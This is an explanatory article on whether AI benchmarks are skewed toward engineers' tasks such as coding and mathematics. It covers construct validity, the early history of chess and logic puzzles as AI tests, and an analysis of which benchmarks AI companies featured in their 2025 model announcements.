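# Anchoring bias in AI evaluation: why engineers measure language models on tasks that suit engineers

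## What does it mean to say that AI testing is anchored on engineers' tasks?

Anchoring bias in AI evaluation is a proposed explanation for the way companies and researchers test language models. Many of the best-known tests consist of problems in programming, mathematics and science, which the people who build the models solve for work and often for fun. According to this explanation, the engineers, researchers and companies that develop the models started from tasks they knew and have moved too little away from them since, which gives them and everyone else a skewed picture of what the models can do. The name comes from a psychology experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974.

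### Models, benchmarks and scores

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This breadth complicates testing. Testers can evaluate a chess program by having it play chess, but no single task covers a program that drafts letters, repairs software and explains tax forms, so somebody has to choose which tasks to test.

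They usually choose a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides each one into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. Another well-known benchmark, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law, and its metric is the share that a model gets right. Even in this simple format, relabelling the options from (A) to (1) could change a model's accuracy by about 5%, according to Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023).

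A test suite is a collection of benchmarks that people use to judge a model as a whole. Producing a single score also requires a rule for combining the results. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current rule at Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, which runs nine benchmarks and takes a weighted average, with 25% each for knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. An earlier version of the index, published in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), had ten components, with weights from 20% for a test of professional knowledge work down to 4% for a measure of how well a model avoids making things up. A few people chose those weights and later changed them. Such choices are hard to make well. Anthropic tried and then dropped BIG-bench, a suite of 204 tests from more than 450 contributors, and reported that working out which tests were important and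 representative would have been a substantial research project in itself.

Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps in a software environment, for instance by opening files, running commands and filling in web forms. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that a row in an agent ranking describes a whole configuration, made up of the model, the tools it may use, the prompts and control logic around it, the rule for when it stops, and the budget. Two companies can therefore enter the same model and get different scores.

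People act on these numbers. Researchers use benchmarks to judge which improvements are worth having, as Bean and colleagues note, and so to decide what to work on next. Companies that train models do the same, with money at stake. Microsoft (2026) describes a loop in which high scores bring adoption, adoption creates pressure to score higher still, and providers tune their training to the evaluations that the industry watches. Buyers consult the results too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute about its draft guide to this kind of testing, invites comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers. The results also make headlines. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis announced that Claude Fable 5 had entered its index in first place, nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. That statement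 doesn't mention the ten weights used to calculate the index.

### When a score supports a claim

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. A construct is a property nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or coding ability. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, separates two inferences that a reader makes from a score. The first is about performance on more questions of the same kind. The second is about the construct, and therefore about performance on differently worded questions, in other formats and in real use. Adding questions and narrowing the error bars makes the first inference safer but not the second.

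The chapter's example is a coding benchmark with stable rankings, whose makers took the problems from a popular tutorial site. The top models are the ones that had the site in their training data, so the scores reflect memory. Anthropic had a similar problem with a real test, which measures social stereotyping on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some of its models scored exactly 0, and the team was pleased until a colleague asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they were not.

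The anchoring claim depends on what psychologists call content validity, the part of validity that concerns whether a test's items cover the whole of what it is meant to measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a "reasoning" benchmark made up only of arithmetic word problems, with no causal, analogical or spatial reasoning. A suite of benchmarks can lack content validity even if each benchmark is sound. Ten excellent programming tests give a buyer very little information about how well a model writes letters of condolence. How much this matters depends on what the publisher of the score claims. A firm that sells a coding assistant needs coding tests, but one that announces progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, needs much broader coverage, meaning the share of occupations, skills or uses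 that its tests touch at least once.

### The wheel of fortune

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of their participants and asked about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The wheel looked random, but they had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65, as Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then moved up or down from that number to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

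In another experiment, the anchor came from the participants' own work. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group shown 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 in the group shown the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated, but stopped far too early. This is a closer parallel to AI testing than the wheel experiment, because the builders also started from what they had already worked out themselves.

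Starting from an anchor is not in itself a mistake. Collins gives the example of someone who wants to bid for a four-bedroom house and starts from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. This is sensible, and the buyer goes wrong only if they adjust too little for the extra bedroom. Collins is criticising researchers who falsely told participants that an AI adviser was 85% accurate, then diagnosed "anchoring bias" when the participants followed its advice. To call a judgement biased, we need an account of what a reasonable person would have concluded from the same information.

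The parallel with AI testing is also loose because anchoring in the 1974 sense concerns numerical estimates, and a choice of test tasks is not a number. The 1974 paper also describes availability, a different mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. An engineer who thinks programming is a typical use of AI because everyone in the office uses it for programming is making an availability error. Critics of AI testing tend to call both "anchoring", which does little harm as long as they make clear what they are claiming.

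### The claim, part by part

The claim has three parts, and each could be true without the others.

*Builders start from tasks they know and value.* Irpan, who works in the field, writes in *Who is AI For?* (2025) that for now "AI is for the AI developers". He says people in AI test models on mathematics and science contests because they respect those contests, even though most people do not care about them. The habit extends beyond the companies. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics as the "general capabilities" that the US government's AI testing centre evaluates automatically.

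*They adjust too little as users and abilities change.* A test suite that suited a research prototype used by programmers may not suit a product used by office workers, teachers and patients. Irpan gives a small example from OpenAI's video generator, Sora. When the company gave filmmakers early access, they found that the model did not respond reliably to "panning" or "tracking", because the descriptions attached to its training data did not record such terms and the researchers had not been thinking like filmmakers. The researchers learned of the gap by asking users, which is a form of adjustment, and Irpan adds that many developers do not ask. Critics make a similar complaint about language models. Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, observes that very few people use them to solve mathematics problems or answer complex scientific questions, while the University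 of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* names rewriting emails, checking grammar and summarising articles as everyday uses that tests rarely touch. Reiter makes an exception for software, where use is wide. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports one count in which agent tests concentrate on computing and mathematics far beyond those fields' share of jobs, but given how widely models are used for software, a large share of coding tests does not by itself prove anchoring.

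*The results mislead.* Someone has to draw a wrong conclusion from them, such as a buyer who picks the worse model for the job or a laboratory that spends a year on the wrong improvement. If everyone read a coding score as a measure of coding alone, a narrow test suite would be incomplete but harmless. Iranmanesh (2026) argues that the omissions are easy to miss because any dominant criterion favours what it can measure and the system otherwise seems to work.

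### Anchoring, convenience and self-interest

Builders might test mostly on code and mathematics for reasons that involve no error of judgement. Answers to these tasks can easily be marked right or wrong, often by a program. Code also earns money, and a model good at it can speed up AI research. Irpan mentions all of these reasons alongside status. A builder who says "we know this suite is lopsided, but it is what we have the means to mark" is acting from convenience, and one who says "coding is our market" is acting from self-interest. Neither is anchored, because neither is mistaken about what the suite covers.

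Anchoring is a sincere error of judgment. Tversky and Kahneman distinguished their effects from wishful thinking and the influence of rewards, noting that several of the errors persisted when people had every reason to be accurate. Evidence for anchoring would therefore be builders who sincerely mistake a narrow test suite for a broad one, or who overestimate how much of all AI use resembles their own. Another sign would be builders staying close to the old tasks even after someone had supplied tests of other work that were just as easy to mark and just as profitable to do well on. Partial movement away from the old tasks would fit anchoring better than none, because people in the 1974 experiments adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. If suites broadened as soon as marking became easy, convenience would be the better explanation.

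The published figures on how people make benchmarks cannot show whether anchoring or convenience keeps new tests close to old ones. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed drew their items only from readily accessible datasets, that a further 27.0% did so in part, and that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. Reuse on that scale would keep new tests close to old ones, as the anchoring claim predicts, but it also saves a great deal of labour. Convenience and anchoring can also reinforce each other. For example, a team may choose an exam because it is easy to obtain, and ten years later everyone treats that kind of exam as the natural measure of ability. Convenience would explain the original choice, but the failure to move away from it would still need a separate explanation.

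### Two ideas with similar names

The claim that AI testing is anchored on engineers' tasks is about the people who write the tests, and it could hold even if models were immune to anchoring. Models do make anchoring errors too. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which an initial number shifted models' answers towards it in numerical estimation, negotiation and decision-making. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that having models reason first reduced the effect more than other remedies, though none removed it.

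Anthropocentric bias is a more closely related idea. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term for judging models by human standards without good reason. They describe two forms. "Auxiliary oversight" means taking a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when the cause was incidental. In one comparison, people had outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a success because the model achieved it differently from how a person would. An example would be dismissing a general method of addition because it isn't the one children learn at school.

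Both errors concern what to infer from a model's test results, whereas anchoring concerns which tests the model is given. A test suite could cover every occupation in the country and still compare models unfairly with people, or it could make fair comparisons but test only code. The remedies are similar, though, since Millière and Rathkopf accept that research must start with human abilities as a template and object only to treating that template as a requirement.

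### How the choice of weights picks the winner

An invented example shows how a narrow suite could mislead. Two models take three tests, each scored out of 100, and two publishers combine the scores with different weights.

| | Code | Office work | Everyday advice | Total, weights 70/20/10% | Total, weights 10/50/40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 59 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 69.5 | 68 |

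With the first set of weights, A's total is 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 80, and it leads by 10.5 points. With the second set, B leads by 9, although the models are the same. A is 20 points ahead on code, 10 behind on office work and 15 behind on advice, so it wins whenever code's weight is above about 43% and loses whenever it is below a third. In between, the result depends on how the publisher splits the remaining weight between office work and advice. Both totals are correct, and a software firm has good reason to use the first, but it is misleading for the publisher to call that total a ranking of general ability.

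Huang measures how fragile such a lead is by finding the smallest change in the weights that eliminates it. Here that change is a shift of 30 percentage points from code to advice, which gives weights of 40/20/40 and a score of 68 for both models. A lead that withstands a shift of that size is fairly sturdy, but a buyer can learn almost nothing from one that disappears after a shift of two or three points.

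Real rankings do move in this way, though not always in the direction the anchoring claim suggests. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models and pick the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. The model MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, so the overall table hid a strength of the kind engineers admire. The rankings also did not divide neatly between code and everything else. The order of models on home maintenance had a correlation above 0.93 with the overall order (1 would mean identical), whereas the correlation for building web pages, a core programming task, was only 0.70.

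Closely matched agents often have no clear order to overturn. Huang took the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, and compared all 45 pairs after giving each software project equal weight. With a margin of two percentage points, five pairs had a clear winner that held up, one pair's result depended on the weights, and 39 were too close to call. Reweighting software projects is a much smaller change than moving from code to office work, so this result doesn't show how often a broader suite would rank the same agents differently.

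## How did chess, proofs and puzzles become the first tests of AI?

By the 1950s, AI researchers were testing machines on their own pastimes. Several of the field's founders explained why they chose these tasks. They often cited convenience, but also a serious theory about how people think.

### Logic and letter puzzles

Before he turned to chess, Allen Newell worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, on a full-scale mock-up of an air-defence station, where crews watched simulated radar and decided when to send up planes. In the summer of 1954 he and Herbert Simon, a consultant to the laboratory, talked at length about using computers to simulate human problem solving or the airmen's decisions. That November Newell heard a talk about a pattern-recognition program and at once began designing a program to learn chess. *In Pursuit of Mind*, by his later collaborators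 Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), attributes the choice to "the perceived difficulty of chess as a form of thought".

Computers of the time had too little memory for his design, so Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw looked for something simpler. They tried geometry, then settled on propositional logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Their program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs of theorems in the book's second chapter. At each step it could combine, modify or break up theorems in many ways, and it used rules of thumb to choose among these options. Simon worked through the procedure by hand in December 1955. On 9 August 1956 the program produced its first proof, of theorem 2.01, which states that a proposition is false if it implies its own falsehood.

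Simon had trained in political science, so he does not fit the picture of an engineer promoting his hobby. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) traces the Logic Theorist back to his account of the individual in his first book, *Administrative Behavior*. Simon wanted to model human problem solving, and he used theorems because he happened to have a book of them on his shelf.

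The three men then built the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve many kinds of problem. They had recorded volunteers thinking aloud over logic problems and found them more goal-directed than the Logic Theorist, so the new program used means-ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked the most important difference and chose an action to reduce it. If that action was not yet possible, the program treated making it possible as a new problem and tackled it the same way. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a trip from Pittsburgh to California. The main difference is the distance, more than 2,000 miles. A flight would cover most of it, but the traveller first has to buy a ticket and get to the airport.

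Newell and Simon also studied people solving the letter puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. Solving it takes patience and arithmetic but almost no knowledge of the world. The right-hand column is 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 is carried. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9, and 0 is taken. A + A, plus any carry, must therefore end in 9, so A is 4 and the L column carries 1. R is the last digit of L + L + 1, so it is odd. It is also greater than 5, because the left-hand column adds G to 5. Since 9 is taken, R is 7 and L is 8. The remaining letters follow quickly, and the sum is 526485 + 197485 = 723970.

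Newell, Shaw and Simon had a theoretical reason to think such tasks would do. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) claimed that a person's program for solving mathematical problems "will be similar in many respects" to the same person's program for choosing a chess move. If so, it hardly matters which puzzle a researcher picks. They were assuming what is now called transfer, where skill at one kind of task improves performance on another. But mathematics and chess are already rather alike, so a similarity between them is little evidence about other kinds of work, such as that of the airmen at their radar screens.

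### Why chess won

The mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess in 1950. He liked the game because its moves and goal were exact, and because it was neither trivial nor too hard. He also noted that people generally believed chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that a machine could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

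A typical master-level chess game has far more possible continuations than any computer could examine. Shannon's method, minimax, therefore looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, for instance by counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9. It then works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can choose between positions worth +3 and −2 to White, and after the second, between positions worth +1 and 0. White should make the second move and expect 0, because Black would answer the first with the reply worth −2.

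Shannon preferred programs that followed only the promising lines, as strong human players do. Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that minimax prevailed anyway. It was easy to program and hard to break, and it played better as computers got faster. After a minimax program won the Association for Computing Machinery's first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

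Ensmenger's title comes from the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who in 1965 had to justify using expensive computer time for correspondence chess. He replied that chess was the drosophila of AI, referring to the fruit fly used in much early genetics research. Ensmenger takes the comparison further than Kronrod probably intended. Fruit flies suited the study of how traits pass between generations, so that study flourished while researchers neglected embryology. Ensmenger argues that chess similarly drew AI research towards fast searching and away from other problems and techniques.

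Exact rules and clear winners don't fully explain why chess became an early test of AI, since checkers, Nim and Go have them too. Ensmenger's explanation is largely cultural. Few people outside Asia played Go, whereas chess had prestige, tournaments, a large technical literature and many players among the people who worked with computers. Turing and Shannon were keen amateurs. IBM's early programmers included a US Open champion, and a 1965 article on hiring advised employers to "look for the chess player, the solver of mathematical puzzles". Firms that hired this way filled the profession with chess players, who, according to Ensmenger, assumed that mastering chess meant having general intelligence. That assumption is the best historical evidence for anchoring in the strict sense, because it was sincere and concerned what the test measured.

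Herbert Simon had written that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This turned out to be wrong. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race.

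### Whose thinking was the model?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that the field, judging by its first projects, had taken intelligence to be whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as playing chess, proving theorems and solving algebra word problems. By that standard, telling a cup from a chair did not count, because any small child can do it.

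Brooks also had a technical objection to the symbol system hypothesis, the idea that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. His 1990 paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess" argued that it relied on "largely unfounded great leaps of faith", in a passage reprinted in How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*. Tellex and Watkins (2026), in *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess*, point out that classical programs received the state of the board ready-made. A robot at a real table has to find the pieces first, which a person had already done for the chess program. In *Intelligence without Reason*, Brooks added that despite researchers' introspection, AI's solutions bore almost no resemblance to how biological systems work. But he did not want engineers to copy animals too closely, because evolution patches old parts together and some of what remains may be a distraction.

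The philosopher Alison Adam asked whose problem solving the programs reproduced. One of her cases was Soar, a general problem-solving system that Newell developed in the 1980s from his studies of people. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) reports her finding that the only people studied were young male students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, working on what she called "rather unnatural tasks". The developers did not think this affected how far their theory applied. York University's *Expert Systems*, a student's summary of her argument, contrasts a chess problem, which suits Soar, with working out how to cook dinner and fetch the children from school.

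Adam showed only that nobody had checked whether other people would solve the puzzles differently, not that they would. But the 1958 paper had itself given a reason to check. It predicted that people with "similar training and abilities" would use similar methods, which is a poor basis for generalising from students at one technical college to everybody.

Adam's other case was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense fact by fact. According to one entry, a driver in late twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. The builders filed this as knowledge rather than belief, but Adam observed that the odds may depend on the driver's race, age, sex and car. The builders openly acknowledged that the view of the world in Cyc was their own, and named it "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe".

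The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork among engineers who built expert systems, programs that combine specialist facts with rules for reasoning from them. She noticed that the engineers systematically left out parts of their own work when they described it. She connected these omissions with how selectively they gathered knowledge from experts, and with the finished systems' tendency to fail abruptly just outside their specialty. Forsythe thought the engineers' unspoken assumptions about what counts as work had contributed to these failures, which the engineers saw as purely technical.

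Forsythe's account drew replies, including one from James Fleck that appears with her answer in the collection described in AcaWiki's *Studying Those Who Study Us*. Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student paper from MIT, argues that the engineers' narrow idea of knowledge came largely from the formal notation they had to use. Any such notation, it says, commits its user to some view of what exists and how to reason about it. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why engineers chose those notations and were content with what they could express. Forsythe's evidence is also only indirectly about task choice, since she studied how people built systems, not how they picked tests.

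### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, while a one-year-old's ability to see and move about remained almost out of reach. People in the field call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills run without conscious effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and people find it laborious. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

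Chess players misjudge even chess in this way. Research that Ensmenger cites found that players rarely think more than one or two moves ahead and rely mostly on perception and familiar patterns, even though looking ahead feels central to the game. A researcher who asks "what do I find difficult?" will tend to choose tasks like chess and leave out most of what the brain does.

Moravec's paradox is still a contrast between hand-picked examples, and they don't support a general rule that whatever is easy for people is hard for computers. Comparing two numbers is easy for both, and in 1988 writing a good novel was hard for people and impossible for machines. The paradox is a reason to distrust one's own sense of effort, but it doesn't provide another way to measure difficulty.

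### Turing's broader test

The best-known early proposal for testing machine intelligence covered much more than chess. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing described an imitation game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge may raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include an addition sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. He later imagines a judge questioning the machine about its choice of words in a poem.

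Turing's test, a typed conversation, is partial evidence against the idea that the founders could think only of puzzles. He used typed messages so that appearance and voice would not matter, but this also removed the seeing and moving that Moravec would later find so difficult for machines. Turing suggested starting either with an abstract activity such as chess or by giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English, and he thought people should try both. He also wrote a chess program on paper before any computer could run it.

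The imitation game was a poor tool for everyday research, whatever its merits as a definition. It needs human judges, who can disagree. It also barely registers small improvements in a program that is far from passing, whereas a chess program's rating could go up a little every year.

### What the puzzles were good for

Those ratings are the strongest argument for chess. Tournament organisers already gave every player a number, and Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes how researchers could use the same scale to measure machines. Researchers could also test changes to a program on thousands of games recorded in chess notation. Ensmenger, despite his criticism, grants that no comparable measure existed for programs that handled ordinary language. Having such a measure mattered in the 1970s, when the Lighthill Report, a harsh British review, led to funding cuts and researchers badly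 needed to demonstrate progress.

Work on proofs and puzzles also produced new programming methods. Writing the Logic Theorist required a new programming language for handling lists of symbols, which introduced ideas that later became fundamental to computer science, such as dynamic memory allocation. Newell and Simon noticed that people solving the letter puzzles used separate pieces of knowledge that each applied only in certain conditions, and this helped lead them to write programs as collections of if-then rules. John McDermott later used such rules to build R1, a program that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Laird and Rosenbloom count it among the first AI systems in daily commercial use.

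A narrow task can yield a general tool, which is a reason to use puzzles in research. But this doesn't show that a machine's score on them measures its intelligence. The General Problem Solver could work on various problems only after a programmer had decided which facts and actions were relevant, and in ordinary life that decision is often the hard part.

### From tournaments to benchmarks

For its first three decades, AI had no agreed way to compare competing approaches. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, date the change to 1987 and after, when funders, above all the US defence research agency DARPA, began to steer researchers towards well-specified tasks with clear measures of success. In what became the Common Task Framework, every team worked on the same dataset, the organisers held back some of the data for testing, and a program scored the results. Lotfi and colleagues,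 drawing on a 2024 history by Koch and Peterson, describe this as a pragmatic way around the old dispute over the nature of intelligence. Researchers could compare teams by their errors without agreeing on what thinking was.

The arrangement made results comparable between laboratories and easy for funders to understand. It also affected which ideas survived. In the late 1990s, neural networks, the basis of today's language models, lost researchers' attention to a rival technique, the support vector machine, which did better on the benchmarks of the day. Researchers had also tried neural methods of translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated for many years because the data, software and expertise had been built around them. In 2012 a result on ImageNet, a benchmark made from a large collection of labelled photographs, did more than any argument to bring neural networks back. Lotfi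 and colleagues object to the delay, and to the loss of other ideas that nobody worked on long enough to give them a second trial.

The new tasks do not fit neatly into a story about engineers' pastimes, because recognising objects in photographs and transcribing speech are close to the everyday abilities that Brooks and Moravec accused the field of overlooking. But the new benchmarks, like chess, still set exact problems and produced a score. In 2021 Raji and colleagues criticised the habit of treating such scores as broad measures of progress, on grounds of construct validity. Even so, Lotfi and colleagues observe that when models approach the top score on one benchmark, researchers usually respond by making another.

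## Which tests do AI companies put forward, and what do they cover?

Companies usually announce a new language model in a blog post with a table of benchmark scores. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 builders named in their 2025 announcements. They found 231 benchmarks in 139 model releases. They studied blog posts because, they argue, researchers and the public now rely on them more than on peer-reviewed papers to judge which model is best.

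### How the count worked

The 11 builders had models that ranked high on the voting website now called LMArena and appeared in a Stanford list of notable models. Seven are Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). For each release, the researchers copied out the benchmarks in the main announcement by hand, and in 27 of the 139 cases they found none. They left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which companies usually report safety tests, because they wanted to know what companies advertise.

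This choice limits what the count can show, because companies run many more tests than they publish. A company may test its model thoroughly on office work but publish a mathematics score instead because it expects that to look better in a blog post. The dataset is therefore evidence of which results companies expect to impress readers, and only indirect evidence of what they measure. It also covers a single year, so it cannot show whether companies emphasized mathematics more or less in 2025 than in 2020.

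Baack and colleagues then sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories based on what each benchmark's authors said it measured. A benchmark could belong to several categories. One of the three researchers assigned all the labels and the others reviewed them, so there is no measure of how often two people working separately would have disagreed.

The companies' own descriptions were not a reliable way to classify the tests, because they kept changing. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, yet only 53.7% of the releases that featured it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who sees a bar marked "reasoning" cannot tell that the model was writing programs. Such labels could come from a belief that programming is reasoning in general, but they could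 also be marketing.

AI companies mostly report different tests. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one company's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. About 7% appeared in announcements from six or more of the 11 companies. The most widely used test, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most used appeared in 16%. A buyer comparing two companies' models has to rely on the few tests that both report, so the content of those tests matters more.

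### Who writes the benchmarks

Companies employ 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, universities 39.0%, non-profit organisations 10.1% and governments 0.4%. The company share rises to 49.3% for benchmarks from 2025, and to 64.5% for those that Western builders used. In 36 cases, a company highlighted a benchmark that it had wholly or partly created. Just over half of these dated from 2025, and OpenAI accounted for ten of the 36.

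These shares count people rather than benchmarks, so a test with hundreds of co-authors outweighs dozens of small ones. They also don't record an author's profession, since a chemist or a lawyer employed by an AI company counts as industry. The figures do show that AI companies increasingly write the tests used on their own models. Finding out whether those tests focus on the developers' own kind of work requires looking at the tasks in them.

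### The fifteen most popular tests

Baack and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by multiplying the number of builders that highlighted each one by the number of releases that did, then taking the square root. This stops a builder that releases a model every fortnight from deciding the ranking by itself. For example, a benchmark that nine builders highlight in 25 releases scores 15, while one that four builders highlight in 36 releases scores only 12.

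| Rank | Test | What it contains | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIME 2025 | US school mathematics contest | Mathematics |
| 2 | GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Mathematics; reasoning and knowledge |
| 3 | LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | Coding |
| 4 | MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU, with ten options per question | Mathematics; reasoning and knowledge |
| 5 | AIME 2024 | The previous year's contest | Mathematics |
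| 6 | MMMU | College-level questions with images | Mathematics; reasoning and knowledge; audio-visual understanding |
| 7 | SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | Coding |
| 8 | SimpleQA | Short factual questions | Factuality |
| 9 | Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions in over 100 subjects | Mathematics; reasoning and knowledge; audio-visual understanding |
| 10 | MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Mathematics; reasoning and knowledge |
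| 11= | MATH | Mathematics competition problems | Mathematics |
| 11= | MMMLU | MMLU in translation | Mathematics; reasoning and knowledge; multilingual performance |
| 13= | Aider Polyglot | Code editing in several programming languages | Coding |
| 13= | IF-Eval | Following explicit instructions | Instruction following |
| 15 | HMMT 2025 | Mathematics tournament for school students | Mathematics |

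AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, ranks third among both Western and Chinese builders. Their other favourites differ more: GPQA Diamond ranks first in the West but eighth in China, while LiveCodeBench ranks first in China but sixth in the West. Builders also drop individual tests quickly, and nearly 72% of the benchmarks they used in 2025 were less than about three years old. But a new test can closely resemble an old one, as with AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which are the same contest in consecutive years.

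### How much of this is mathematics?

Baack and colleagues write that 41.7% of the 15 tests evaluate mathematics, but the table shows that ten of the 15 do, or two-thirds. The 41.7% figure matches the share of labels instead, since the tests carry 24 labels in total and ten of them are "mathematics".

Neither number is a good measure of how mathematical the tests are. GPQA Diamond and MMLU both have the mathematics label, but GPQA Diamond's questions are on chemistry, physics and biology, though many no doubt need calculation, and two-thirds of MMLU's questions are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. By a stricter count, four of the 15 tests consist entirely of mathematics problems (the two AIMEs, MATH and HMMT) and three entirely of programming problems, for a total of seven. GPQA Diamond is entirely natural science. The other seven are five mixed exams, a test of factual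 recall and a test of following instructions. None of the 15 assesses the quality of a piece of writing or any professional task outside software.

The full set of 231 benchmarks is more varied than its best-known members. The paper's counts by year imply that about 51 have the mathematics label (22%, against two-thirds of the top 15) and about 25 the coding label. Another 46 or so involve interpreting images, sound or video. Writing style and health advice have two each. Builders do try other kinds of test, but the ones that several of them use tend to involve mathematics. One reason is that mathematics contests supply fresh problems with agreed answers every year, which the AI industry doesn't have to pay for, while most other kinds of work have no such supply.

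### What counts as general knowledge

Nearly three-quarters (74.5%) of the announcements featured at least one of five tests that Baack and colleagues classify as "general knowledge application". These five matter most for the anchoring claim because their makers present them as broad.

| Test | Subjects, as a share of questions |
|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | Science, technology, engineering and mathematics 33%; humanities 23%; social sciences 21%; other 23% |
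| GPQA Diamond (2023) | Chemistry 47%; physics 43%; biology 10% |
| MMMU (2023) | Engineering 26%; science 23%; medicine 17%; business 14%; art and design 11%; humanities and social science 9% |
| MMLU-Pro (2024) | Natural sciences 26%; business and economics 14%; health and psychology 14%; mathematics 11%; engineering and computer science 11%; law 9%; philosophy and history 7%; other 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Mathematics 41%; biology and medicine 11%; computer science and AI 10%; physics 9%; humanities and social science 9%; chemistry 7%; engineering 4%; other 9% |

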